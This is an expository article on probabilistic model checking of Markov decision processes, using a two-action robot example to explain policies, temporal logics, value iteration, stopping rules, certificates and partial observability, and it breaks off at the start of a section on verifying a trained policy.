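# Verifying Markov decision processes against temporal specifications, and what a check of one fixed configuration leaves open

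## Markov decision processes, policies and temporal specifications

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent whose actions have random outcomes. At each step the agent takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends on the current state and that action. The model comes from operations research. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, trace it to a problem that Bellman posed in 1957, in which a machine may break down or turn out defective items and its operator must decide when to inspect it, repair it or order new parts. Operations researchers usually look for the decisions with the lowest cost. Since the 1980s computer scientists have also used the model to find the probability that a system meets a requirement about the order of events, such as "the robot reaches its goal and hits nothing on the way".

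Probabilistic model checking automatically checks a model against a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how states follow one another. It returns either a yes or no or the probability that the model meets the requirement. According to Kwiatkowska and Parker in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, its main advantage is exhaustiveness, meaning that it covers every execution of the model, whereas simulation covers only a sample. The result applies only to the model, with the numbers the modeller put into it.

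### A robot with two actions

For example, a robot might have to cross a room. It starts in state s0 and can go fast or slow. Going fast takes it to the goal with probability 0.9 and into a crash with probability 0.1. Going slow takes it to the goal with probability 0.5, into a crash with probability 0.02, and leaves it in s0 with probability 0.48, where it has to choose again. The goal and crash states are final. The robot must have a probability of at least 0.95 of reaching the goal without crashing.

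Formally, an MDP is a tuple. The definition that Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, give has six components, and up to a change of letters they are (S, s0, Act, δ, AP, L):

- S is a finite set of states. The robot has three: s0, goal and crash.
- s0 is the initial state.
- Act is a finite set of actions: fast, slow, and an idle action called stay for the two final states.
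- δ is the transition function. It maps a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states, so δ(s0, slow) gives 0.5 to goal, 0.02 to crash and 0.48 to s0.
- AP is a set of atomic propositions, elementary facts that are true or false in a state. The robot needs two, "goal" and "crash".
- L is the labelling, which maps each state to the propositions that are true there. In s0 neither is.

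The function δ is partial because an action need not be available in every state. For example, the robot cannot go fast once it has crashed. Every state must have at least one available action, so the final states have the action *stay*, which leads back to the same state with probability 1. The transition probabilities make up the *dynamics* of the MDP. A Markov chain is an MDP with exactly one available action in each state, so its transitions depend only on chance.

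The model assigns no probability to the choice between fast and slow. Such a choice is called nondeterministic, and it can represent different things. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues list an environment whose behaviour is unknown, the order in which parallel processes run, and details that the modeller left open. The choice can also belong to a controller, as it does for the robot. The distinction matters when deciding whether a requirement should hold for every way of choosing or for at least one.

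A *path* is one complete execution, an infinite sequence s0 a0 s1 a1 s2 ... of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. A robot that reaches the goal on its second slow move follows the path s0, slow, s0, slow, goal, stay, goal, stay, and so on. A finite path is the beginning of such a sequence, ending in a state.

### Policies and induced Markov chains

The probability that the robot reaches the goal is not yet defined, because the model doesn't specify how often the robot goes fast. A *policy* specifies how the robot chooses its actions. In its most general form, it is a function that maps each finite path, the history so far, to a probability distribution over the actions available in the path's last state. Other authors call it an adversary, scheduler or strategy.

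Most policies of practical interest are simpler than that. A *deterministic* policy puts all the probability on one action each time, while a *randomised* one may spread it over several. A *memoryless* policy looks only at the current state, while a *history-dependent* one may also consider how the robot got there. Finite-memory policies lie between these two and keep a finite set of modes and a rule for moving between them. "Go slow once, then fast" is a two-mode policy for the robot. "Toss a fair coin in s0 every time" is memoryless and randomised. The robot's only two policies that are both memoryless and deterministic are "always fast" and "always slow".

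Once a policy σ has settled every choice, what remains is purely random, and this remainder is the *induced Markov chain*. In the general construction its states are the finite paths of the MDP. From a history ending in state s, the chain moves to the same history extended by action a and state s′ with probability

σ(history)(a) × δ(s, a)(s′),

that is, the probability that the policy takes a, times the probability that a leads to s′. This chain has infinitely many states. For a memoryless policy the histories that end in the same state behave alike, and the chain collapses to one with as many states as the MDP. Under always slow the robot's induced chain has three states and a single row of interesting numbers: 0.5, 0.02, 0.48.

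The set of all infinite paths that begin with a given finite path is called a *cylinder*, and its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along that finite path. A standard theorem shows that these values extend uniquely to a probability measure over sets of infinite paths, including every set that a temporal formula can describe. The probability that a requirement holds is the measure of the set of paths that meet it.

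For the robot the sums are short. Always fast reaches the goal in one step or crashes, so its value is 0.9. Under always slow the robot can arrive at the first attempt (0.5), at the second (0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24), at the third (0.48² × 0.5 = 0.1152), and so on. These cylinders do not overlap, and the geometric series adds up to

0.5 / (1 − 0.48) = 0.5 / 0.52 ≈ 0.9615.

The same number solves the equation x = 0.5 + 0.48x, where x is the probability of success from s0. The first term is the probability that the robot arrives on the next step, and the second is the probability that it stays in s0 and succeeds later. The probability of a crash is 0.02 / 0.52 ≈ 0.0385. The robot could also stay in s0 forever, but the probability of that is the limit of 0.48ⁿ, which is 0.

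The always-slow policy meets the 0.95 requirement and the always-fast policy does not, because slow attempts reach the goal 25 times for every crash and fast attempts only 9 times. Repeating an undecided slow attempt does not change its odds. Two policies that mix the speeds have success probabilities in between: slow once and then fast gives 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.932, and the fair coin gives 0.7 / 0.76 ≈ 0.921.

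### Temporal operators

A *temporal specification* is a requirement on how states follow one another. Two operators suffice to build most of them. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, define them by position on a path, where position 0 is the start:

- **Next.** X φ holds at position i if φ holds at position i + 1.
- **Until.** φ₁ U φ₂ holds at position i if φ₂ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ₁ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

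"Eventually φ", written F φ, abbreviates true U φ and means that φ holds at some point, with no constraint on the states before it. "Always φ", written G φ, abbreviates ¬F ¬φ and means that φ holds in every state from here on. U, F and G each have a step-bounded form. In φ₁ U≤k φ₂, the position j at which φ₂ holds must be at most k steps ahead. F≤k φ means that φ holds within k steps, and G≤k φ means that φ holds for at least the next k steps. Each step is one transition of the model, so if the robot's transitions take two seconds in one place and a minute in another, k steps do not correspond to a fixed amount of time.

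The formula φ₁ U φ₂ requires φ₂ to occur eventually. A robot that stands still forever, for example, satisfies G ¬crash but violates ¬crash U goal. The first formula is enough when only safety matters, and the second is appropriate when the robot must also reach the goal.

Step bounds also show why history-dependent policies belong in the definition. Suppose the robot must arrive within two steps. Always choosing the fast action succeeds with probability 0.9 and always choosing the slow one with 0.74, but choosing slow first and then fast succeeds with 0.932. The best action in s0 is therefore slow with two steps left and fast with one. A memoryless policy cannot take the number of remaining steps into account, and even the best randomised one succeeds with probability only about 0.901. Baier and colleagues note that, in general, an optimal policy needs memory for step-bounded reachability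 but not for unbounded reachability.

### Two logics, PCTL and LTL

The operators describe paths. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) turns such a description into a statement about a state by putting a threshold on its probability. Its grammar has two levels:

- State formulas: φ ::= true | a | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P⋈p [ ψ ]
- Path formulas: ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤k φ

Here a is an atomic proposition, p is a number between 0 and 1, and ⋈ is one of ≤, <, > and ≥. In a Markov chain, state s satisfies P⋈p [ ψ ] if the probability that a path from s satisfies ψ stands in the relation ⋈ to p. The probability itself is often more useful than a true-or-false answer, so the outermost operator can also be written P=? [ ψ ], which returns the probability. "Eventually" can be written directly in the grammar, and "always" can be written using negation, since "φ always holds with probability at least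 p" is equivalent to "¬φ eventually holds with probability at most 1 − p".

A probability threshold of 1 is slightly weaker than requiring the property to hold on every path. Under the always-slow policy, P≥1 [ F (goal ∨ crash) ] is true in s0 even though there is a path on which the robot neither arrives nor crashes, because that path has probability 0.

In PCTL a P must stand in front of every temporal operator. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has no P at all and lets the temporal operators nest freely:

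- LTL formulas: ψ ::= true | a | ψ ∧ ψ | ¬ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

An LTL formula describes a pattern, which can be complex, over a whole single path. Probability is applied only once, to measure the set of paths that satisfy the formula. PCTL formulas can nest probabilities, as in "with probability 0.9 the robot reaches a state from which a crash has probability below 0.01", which LTL cannot express. A larger logic, PCTL*, contains both.

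### Four safety requirements as formulas

**Reach-avoid.** "Reach the goal without crashing, with probability at least 0.95" becomes

P≥0.95 [ ¬crash U goal ].

This is the robot's specification. Since a crash is final in the example, F goal would have the same probability. If the robot could bump into a wall and carry on, the two probabilities could differ, and the specification would need the ¬crash.

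**Deadline.** "Reach the goal without crashing within six steps, with probability at least 0.95" becomes

P≥0.95 [ ¬crash U≤6 goal ].

Under the always-slow policy, the probability of success is 0.5 within one step, 0.74 within two, 0.855 within three, 0.910 within four and 0.937 within five. It is 0.9498 within six steps, just below the threshold, and 0.9559 within seven. The policy therefore meets the untimed requirement but fails the requirement with a six-step deadline.

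**Response.** Suppose now that the robot patrols a building without end, and that it should stop within three steps whenever an obstacle appears, "with 99 per cent probability". This sentence is ambiguous, and the two logics suggest different readings. In LTL the natural formula is

G (obstacle → F≤3 stopped),

with the threshold 0.99 on the path as a whole. (LTL spells out the bounded F with nested X operators.) In PCTL one would write

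P≥1 [ G (obstacle → P≥0.99 [ F≤3 stopped ]) ],

which puts the threshold on each occasion separately. If the robot stops in time with probability exactly 0.99 at each obstacle, independently of the others, the PCTL formula is true. The probability that it has stopped in time at all of the first hundred obstacles is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, and over an endless patrol with endless obstacles it is 0. The LTL requirement therefore fails at any positive threshold, for the same robot and what looked like the same sentence.

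The LTL formula G F charger expresses "the robot repeatedly returns to its charger." It requires that at every position on the path, the robot is either at the charger or will be later, so it is there infinitely often. F G charger means that from some point on, the robot never leaves the charger. PCTL does not allow G F under a single P operator, because the argument of G must be a state formula and F charger is a path formula.

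### From hostile schedulers to all policies

All of these formulas have a clear meaning on a Markov chain, but on an MDP their meaning also depends on which policy they refer to. The usual choice of policy reflects the field's early work on randomised programs, in which processes toss coins to break a symmetry between them. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) recalls that it was difficult to establish the correctness of such programs, particularly when several processes ran in parallel. In the early 1980s, a program counted as correct if it met its specification with probability 1. Concurrency added a scheduler that decides which process moves next, and *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) required the program to meet its specification with probability 1 even under the worst scheduler. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis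 continued this work in *Verifying Temporal Properties of Finite State Probabilistic Programs* (1988). Their later article showed that checking concurrent programs takes time doubly exponential in the length of an LTL formula, and that this is unavoidable. PCTL introduced thresholds other than 1, first for Markov chains. *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems* (Bianco and de Alfaro, 1995) then gave algorithms for models that also contain nondeterministic choices, with a running time polynomial in the size of the system. Robust software followed in the 2000s, with the model checker PRISM among the leading tools. Storm, also widely used, is about ten years old. More recently, robotics and planning have shifted some of the interest from checking a given system to constructing a policy that meets a specification.

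PCTL on MDPs also takes the worst case over policies. A state s satisfies P⋈p [ ψ ] if, for *every* policy σ, including randomised and history-dependent ones, the probability of ψ from s under σ stands in the relation ⋈ to p. A lower bound such as ≥ 0.95 therefore holds if the minimum probability over all policies meets it, and an upper bound holds if the maximum does, as the PRISM manual explains.

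On this reading, the robot's MDP violates P≥0.95 [ ¬crash U goal ], because always fast reaches only 0.9. It also violates P<0.95 [ ¬crash U goal ], because always slow reaches 0.9615. Both verdicts are correct, because the negation of "every policy achieves at least 0.95" is "some policy achieves less", which is much weaker than "every policy achieves less". In nested formulas, each P ranges over all policies afresh, regardless of the policy considered for the P outside it.

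When nobody controls the scheduler, one wants a guarantee that covers every policy. That is usually too strong a requirement for a robot whose designers choose the policy, and it is more useful to ask whether some policy meets the specification. Volk and colleagues count both the universal and the existential form among the standard queries. If the policy is already fixed, for example because a training run produced it, neither quantifier is needed, and one evaluates the formula on the Markov chain that the policy induces.

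A *configuration* is one choice of policy together with one choice of dynamics. Always slow with the probabilities 0.5, 0.02 and 0.48 is one configuration, and its value for the robot's specification is 0.9615. Always fast with the original dynamics is a second, with value 0.9. A third is always slow on a slippery floor, where a slow attempt ends in a crash with probability 0.04 and leaves the robot in s0 with probability 0.46. Its value is 0.5 / 0.54 ≈ 0.926, below the threshold. Each configuration induces one Markov chain, and evaluating a formula on that chain gives a result for that configuration only. The quantifier over policies in PCTL covers every configuration with the same dynamics, but it does not vary the dynamics.

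## The best and worst case over all policies

Two numbers are enough to check a guarantee for every policy, even though a history-dependent policy may act differently after each of infinitely many histories. The *maximum probability* of a specification is the highest probability that any policy achieves with the dynamics held fixed, and the *minimum probability* is the lowest. For the robot, the maximum is 0.9615, achieved by the always-slow policy, and the minimum is 0.9, achieved by the always-fast policy.

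For reachability formulas such as F goal, the search needs to consider only memoryless deterministic policies. Every finite MDP has one that attains the maximum probability, as Baier and colleagues recall, and one that attains the minimum. A reach-avoid formula such as ¬crash U goal reduces to reachability once the modeller makes the crash states final. A model with n states and two actions in each has 2ⁿ memoryless deterministic policies, so trying them one at a time works only for tiny models. Model checkers instead compute the best (or worst) probability of success from each state.

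### Values 0 and 1 from the graph

Before doing any arithmetic, a model checker usually analyses the model as a graph, which shows which transitions exist but not how probable they are. The maximum probability of reaching the target is 0 from any state that has no path to it. To find the states where the maximum is 1, Baier and colleagues describe an algorithm that removes every state that cannot reach the target, along with every action that might lead into a removed state. It then removes the states that have no action left, and repeats the whole process until nothing changes.

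In the robot's model, the graph analysis immediately removes the crash state. It then removes both fast and slow, since either action can lead to a crash. This leaves s0 with no actions, so the analysis removes s0 too, and only the goal remains. The analysis thus shows that the goal has value 1, the crash state has value 0, and the value of s0 lies strictly between them.

Computing the minimum involves finding the states from which some policy can avoid the target forever. The robot's only such state is the crash. If it had an action *wait* that kept it in s0 with probability 1, it could wait forever, and its minimum probability of reaching the goal would drop from 0.9 to 0. The maximum would stay at 0.9615.

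### The Bellman equations

The remaining states need numbers. The value of an action is the average of the values of its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and the value of a state is that of its best action:

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) × x(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

These are the Bellman equations, one per state. For the minimum, min replaces max. In the crash state the equation reads x = x, which every number solves, and this is one reason for fixing the zeros beforehand. With the goal at 1 and the crash at 0, the robot has one equation left:

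x = max(0.9, 0.5 + 0.48x).

For the maximum, slow is the better action: if fast were better, x would be 0.9, but slow would then yield 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.932. Solving x = 0.5 + 0.48x gives x = 0.5 / 0.52 ≈ 0.9615. For the minimum, fast is the action to choose and x = 0.9, because slow would yield more.

A model with thousands of states has thousands of such equations, which depend on one another. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming, the usual ways of solving them. In the worst case, value iteration and policy iteration take time exponential in the size of the model, while linear programming takes polynomial time.

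### Value iteration

Value iteration starts from numbers that are certainly not too high, 1 for the target states and 0 for all others, and keeps substituting the current numbers into the right-hand side of the Bellman equations. For the robot:

- x₁ = max(0.9, 0.5 + 0.48 × 0) = 0.9
- x₂ = max(0.9, 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.9) = 0.932
- x₃ = max(0.9, 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.932) ≈ 0.947

Further rounds give 0.9547, 0.9583 and 0.9600, converging to 0.9615. From the first round on, each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.48, the probability that a slow attempt leaves the outcome undecided.

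Each round extends the calculation by one step into the future, so x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the maximum probabilities of reaching the goal within one, two and three steps. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* that a step-bounded formula therefore needs only a fixed number of rounds, so there is no need to check for convergence.

The action that attains the maximum in round k is the best action with k steps left. For the robot, that action is fast in round 1 and slow in every later round. Value iteration therefore also finds the best step-counting policy for a deadline, which for two steps is slow and then fast. Always going slow just misses the requirement with a six-step deadline, but going slow five times and then fast meets it with 0.9600. A counting policy would reach 0.95 even with a four-step deadline. Without a deadline, always going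 slow is optimal because there is no last step on which to go fast.

### Policy iteration and linear programming

Policy iteration evaluates a whole policy exactly, by solving the linear equations of the induced Markov chain, and then checks in each state whether another action would do better given those values. If so, it switches to that action and repeats the process with the new policy. Suppose it starts with always fast, which has value 0.9. Going slow once and then continuing as before would yield 0.932, so it switches to always slow, whose value is 0.9615. Going fast would now yield only 0.9, so the algorithm halts. It always halts, because every switch strictly improves the policy and there are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies.

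Linear programming turns the maximum in the Bellman equations into a set of inequalities. The value of a state must be at least the value of each of its actions, and the solver looks for the smallest numbers that satisfy this. For the robot, it minimises x subject to

x ≥ 0.9 and x ≥ 0.5 + 0.48x.

The second inequality simplifies to x ≥ 0.9615, so the minimum is 0.9615. In a larger model, the solver minimises the sum of all the values. Volk and colleagues build a small model checker this way in a few lines of Python, and note that people like the approach because further constraints are easy to add.

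Both methods are exact in theory. In practice, the accuracy of policy iteration depends on the solver that evaluates the policies, and Hartmanns and colleagues prove that a small solver error can cause a large error in the result. In their example, action a succeeds with probability 0.1. Action b leads back to the start with probability 1 − δ and otherwise succeeds or fails with equal probability, so repeating b eventually succeeds with probability 0.5. Starting with the policy that chooses a, policy iteration compares 0.1 with the value of taking b once and then a, which is higher by only 0.4δ. If the solver's error ε is large enough to hide that difference (δ < 2.5ε), the algorithm keeps a and reports about 0.1 instead of the correct maximum, 0.5.

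### When to stop

Value iteration approaches the maximum but in general never reaches it, so it needs a stopping rule. For years, model checkers stopped when a round changed the values by less than a small threshold, such as 10⁻⁶, but the answer under this rule can be arbitrarily wrong.

A state might move to the goal with probability 10⁻⁷, to failure with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stay where it is. The true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5, since the two outcomes are equally likely and one of them happens eventually. Value iteration starts at 0, and the first round raises the value to 10⁻⁷. That change is below the convergence threshold, so the algorithm stops and reports 10⁻⁷.

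If the process stays in a state with probability q on each step, the remaining error is the latest change multiplied by q / (1 − q). For the slow robot this factor is about 0.92, so a small change means a small error. For the state above it is about five million. Measuring the change relative to the current value helps only partly. With a relative threshold of 10⁻⁶, the iteration runs for about 900,000 rounds and then stops at about 0.083.

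The error can also let an unsafe system pass when the target is a bad outcome, because it underestimates the probability of reaching it. In this example failure has the same probability as success, so a check of "the maximum probability of failure is at most 0.01" would compute 10⁻⁷ and pass a system that fails half the time.

There was no good remedy until about a decade ago, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024). A theoretical bound on the number of rounds existed, but it was exponential and far too pessimistic for most models. Then two groups independently found the method that became known as *interval iteration*. It runs a second iteration from above, starting at 1 for every state whose value is not known to be 0, and stops when the upper and lower numbers are close enough. For the robot, the upper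 numbers are 0.98, 0.9704 and 0.9658, so after three rounds the maximum must lie between 0.9474 and 0.9658. One more round raises the lower bound to 0.9547, which shows that some policy reaches 0.95. For the state with the tiny probabilities, the first round only narrows the interval from [0, 1] to [0.0000001, 0.9999999], so the algorithm continues. It would need about 69 million rounds to bring the interval's width below 10⁻⁶, which is slow, but the result would be correct.

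### End components

The upper numbers do not always come down. Give the robot the action *wait* again, and its equation becomes

x = max(0.9, 0.5 + 0.48x, x).

Every number from 0.9615 to 1 now solves the equation. The iteration from below still converges to 0.9615, the smallest solution. The iteration from above starts at 1 and stays there, because waiting preserves whatever value one assumed for s0, even a baseless one.

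The cause is an *end component*, a set of states in which some policy can stay forever and still get from any state to any other. Here it is s0 with the action *wait*. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that on models with such components the upper bound is often the trivial 1. To fix this, one finds the *maximal* end components, those not contained in a larger one, and collapses each into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. For the robot, this removes *wait*, and the upper numbers converge again.

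*Optimistic value iteration* updates only the lower bounds until they seem to have settled, then guesses upper bounds slightly above them and tests the guess with the Bellman equations. If one more round doesn't raise the guessed value of any state, the guesses are upper bounds. For the robot, 0.97 passes because 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.97 = 0.9656, which is lower. The guess 0.961 fails because the round would raise it to 0.9613, so the algorithm has to keep iterating. Another variant, *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), derives its bounds from the probability of having reached the target within k steps and the probability of still being undecided after them.

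### How the algorithms do in practice

Hartmanns and colleagues ran all of these methods on 80 benchmark problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. They used two model checkers, Storm and mcsta, and ten solvers for linear programs, and counted a result as wrong if it was off by more than a thousandth of the true value, where they knew it. Some of the results:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
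|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, naive stopping rule (Storm) | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration, naive stopping rule (mcsta) | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Interval iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi (Storm) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming with SoPlex, exact arithmetic (Storm) | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Linear programming's theoretical advantage did not show up in practice, even with commercial solvers. The sound variants of value iteration are somewhat slower because of the guarantee they provide, but they finished nearly all of these benchmarks. Hartmanns and colleagues recommend optimistic value iteration as a default, but stress that no method is best everywhere. On a separate set of 200 numerically difficult models from a runtime-monitoring application, the variants of value iteration did clearly worse than the other two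 families of methods.

They also built a family of small models to make every method that rounds its numbers give wrong answers. A player starts between two chains of length n, one ending in a win and the other in a loss. The action *move* goes one step along the chain or back to the start, with probability 1/2 each. The action *jump* goes straight to one of the two ends at random. Jumping immediately gives a 0.5 chance of winning and looks best at first. Moving patiently gives 2/3, but the computation has to carry this advantage back along the whole chain before it affects the start. With n = 20, value iteration with the naive rule reports a maximum of 0.500 and a minimum of 0.247, where the true values are 2/3 and 1/3. Gurobi with default settings is right only up to n = 18, and Storm's policy iteration only up to n = 20. Tightening Gurobi's tolerance to the lowest value it accepts raises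 its limit to n = 28. Exact arithmetic gives the right answer but takes longer.

On the 80 benchmarks, mcsta's implementation of interval iteration gave 12 wrong results, although the algorithm has been proved sound. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these errors at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components, which a proof of the algorithm does not rule out.

### Certificates

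*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check a model checker's results, which can be wrong because of bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors, or mistakes in external software such as linear programming solvers. The model checker outputs a certificate along with its result. The certificate consists of a few numbers per state, which a much simpler program can use to confirm the result without trusting how the model checker found it.

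A certificate for an upper bound on the maximum probability assigns one number to each state. As in optimistic value iteration, the test is that one round of the Bellman equations must not raise any of these numbers. Passing this test with a value of 0.97 for the robot's starting state proves that no policy succeeds from there with probability above 0.97.

A certificate for a lower bound needs both the reverse of this test and a *ranking function*. The reverse test requires that one round not lower any number. The claim 0.96 passes, since 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.96 = 0.9608, but if the robot can wait, the claim 1 passes too, even though the robot cannot achieve it. The ranking function rules out such false claims by giving, for each state, a number of steps in which the target is reachable using only actions that do not lower the claimed value. For the claim 0.96, *slow* is such an action and can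 reach the goal in one step. For the claim 1, the only such action is *wait*, which never leads to the goal, so no finite number of steps is enough and the certificate is invalid.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved the soundness of these certificates in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and generated a verified certificate checker from the proof. They used the checker to certify reference results in a standard benchmark collection. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) instead verifies the algorithm itself, including its preprocessing. Certificates seem more practical for a tool that changes often, since a new optimisation doesn't require a new proof.

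### LTL formulas

Everything so far concerns reaching a set of states. An LTL formula can describe patterns that no set of states captures, because whether a path is on track to satisfy the formula depends on the path's history. The standard method adds memory of the relevant history to the model and then solves a reachability problem.

Suppose the robot's errand requires two crossings. Let s0 carry the label "base", and let the goal state have an additional action *return*, which takes the robot back to s0 with probability 1. The requirement is

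F (goal ∧ F base) ∧ F G goal.

In words, the robot reaches the goal, later returns to base, and eventually stays at the goal forever.

**The automaton.** The model checker translates the formula into a deterministic automaton that reads the labels along the path, one state at a time, and records progress. Four automaton states are enough here:

- q0: the robot has not reached the goal yet.
- q1: it has reached the goal and has not been back at base since.
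- q2: it has been back at base and is not at the goal now.
- q3: it has been back at base and is at the goal now.

A path satisfies the formula exactly if the automaton stays in q3 from some point on. This is a Rabin condition, which consists of pairs (B, G) of sets of automaton states. A path meets the condition if, for at least one pair, the automaton visits B only finitely often and G infinitely often. Here one pair suffices, with B = {q0, q1, q2} and G = {q3}. The automaton has to be deterministic because the robot chooses its actions without knowing future random outcomes, while a nondeterministic automaton's choices could depend on them.

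The model checker then combines the MDP with the automaton to form their product. Each state of the product pairs an MDP state with an automaton state, such as (s0, q0), and the actions and probabilities are those of the robot. Only six of the twelve pairs are reachable: (s0, q0), (goal, q1), (s0, q2), (goal, q3), and the crash state paired with q0 and with q2.

Under any policy, the path eventually settles in an end component with probability 1. For each Rabin pair, the model checker therefore deletes the states in B and searches the rest for maximal end components that contain a state in G. In the example, the only one is (goal, q3) with the action *stay*. A policy that reaches this state can then satisfy the formula with certainty.

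The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is now the maximum probability of reaching (goal, q3), so the methods described above apply. The robot has to cross twice, which makes the maximum 0.9615² ≈ 0.9246, so no policy completes the errand with probability at least 0.95.

The best policy is memoryless on the product. On the robot's own model it needs two modes, because in the goal state the robot must return the first time and stay the second time. If the formula were G F base ∧ G F goal, which requires the robot to go back and forth forever, the maximum probability would be 0. No end component contains both s0 and the goal, because either action in s0 can cause a crash, so over infinitely many trips the robot crashes with probability 1.

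Because of the automaton, the time remains doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which Courcoubetis and Yannakakis showed is unavoidable. The time is only polynomial in the size of the model, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues. If the formula has one temporal operator applied to simple propositions, as in ¬crash U goal, no automaton is needed and the time grows only linearly with the length of the formula. Requirements tend to be short, so the size of the model is usually the bigger problem.

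### A board game and the state explosion

An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states can still be impractical, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. A robot with thirty independent on-off components has 2³⁰ states, over a billion, even without modelling its position.

The Storm tutorial by Volk and colleagues illustrates the effect with a children's game called Orchard. Four trees bear four pieces of fruit each, and a raven starts five steps from the orchard. In each round the players throw a die. Four faces each show a kind of fruit, and the players pick one piece of that kind if any is left. If the die lands on the raven face, the raven moves a step closer. The last face is a basket, which lets the players choose any fruit. They win if they collect all the fruit before the raven arrives.

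Each tree can hold zero to four pieces, the raven can be in six positions, and the model also records the current throw, which gives 22,469 reachable states. A fifth kind of fruit, with its own face on the die, would raise the number to about 128,000. The players have a real decision only when the die shows the basket, but the game still has more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ memoryless deterministic policies. Storm finds the best policy by value iteration in about 0.015 seconds, and that policy wins with probability 0.6314.

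In the tutorial, policy iteration took 0.24 seconds and optimistic value iteration took 0.018. All three methods used the default precision of 10⁻⁶, and their answers agree to six decimal places. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815. That is within 0.1 of the right answer, but anyone checking whether the players can win with probability 0.6 would have wrongly concluded that they can't.

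A model checker can also output the policy, although a list of thousands of choices explains little. By default the smallest description that Volk and colleagues obtained was a decision tree with 15 layers. After they allowed the tree to compare the amounts of fruit left, and had a tool search for a policy that such a tree could express, a simple rule came out: take from the fullest tree. How well the players choose also affects the length of the game, but not by much. Its expected length lies between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds whatever they do. (The tutorial goes on to evaluate a fixed policy on other requirements and to make the die's probabilities uncertain.)

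Orchard is small by the standards of the field. Brázdil and colleagues report that linear programming often falls behind beyond a few thousand states, and that even value iteration runs out of time or memory beyond a few million. There are several ways to push the limit:

- **Decision diagrams** store the model in compressed form by exploiting its regularities. For Orchard, a diagram with 946 nodes represents all 44,954 transitions.
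- **Bisimulation minimisation** merges states that behave alike. It removes 95 per cent of Orchard's states, which is plausible for a game in which the four kinds of fruit are interchangeable.
- **Partial exploration** builds only the part of the model that matters for the answer. The algorithm simulates paths, updates lower and upper bounds along them, and stops when the bounds for the initial state are close. Unexplored states simply keep the bounds 0 and 1.

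None of these works well on every model. Hartmanns and colleagues found that computing the bisimulation took more time than it saved on almost all of their 80 benchmarks. Partial exploration helps if most of the probability stays in a small region, but can otherwise slow the analysis down.

### Policies that cannot see the whole state

The maximum is taken over all policies, including those that use the exact state at every step. Real robots rely on sensors, which may not reveal the full state. Suppose an obstacle stands behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and the robot has to pick a door. The position of the obstacle is part of the state, so the best policy in the MDP always picks the free door and succeeds with probability 1, but a robot that cannot see through doors succeeds with probability 0.5.

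A *partially observable* MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a function that assigns one to each state. A policy may use only the observations and actions so far. Memoryless policies are no longer enough, because past observations carry information about the present state. A *belief* summarizes that information as a probability distribution over the states the system might be in. One can treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP, but that MDP may have infinitely many states.

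Partial observability makes the problem much harder. The problem is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can determine for every partially observable MDP (POMDP) and every threshold whether some policy reaches the target with a probability above the threshold. In an ordinary MDP, graph analysis can determine whether some policy visits a set of states infinitely often with positive probability. Baier and colleagues report that this question is also undecidable for POMDPs, though restricting the search to finite-memory policies makes such questions decidable in exponential time. Tools therefore explore part of the belief space and compute bounds.

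Volk and colleagues try this on Orchard. They hide the amounts of fruit, so the players see only which kinds are still available, which reduces the 22,469 states to 546 observations. The best winning probability doesn't change, because the players know how much fruit there was at the start and can keep count. In a variant, someone steals fruit at random before the game begins. This makes the game easier, since there is less to collect, but the players can no longer work out how much is left by counting. The best policy now wins with probability 0.6657 with a full view of the trees and 0.6599 without it. The loss is small here, but in the example of the two doors it is half the total probability, and one can't tell from the MDP alone which case applies.

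Under partial observation, every policy is also a policy of the underlying MDP, so its probability of success lies between the minimum and maximum computed there. If the minimum meets the requirement, so does every policy that a robot with poor sensors could follow. But even if the maximum meets the requirement, the robot may be unable to carry out the policy that achieves it.

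## The verification of one trained policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase them. The policy is usually a neural network that takes the current state as a list of numbers and computes a score or a probability for each action. Rewards can penalise crashes, but training does not guarantee that the probability of a crash stays below any particular level. The minimum and maximum probabilities over all policies may not be enough to determine whether the trained policy meets a requirement. For the robot they are 0.9 and 0.9615, and the required 0.95 lies between them, so one has to evaluate the network itself.

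### Building the chain from the network

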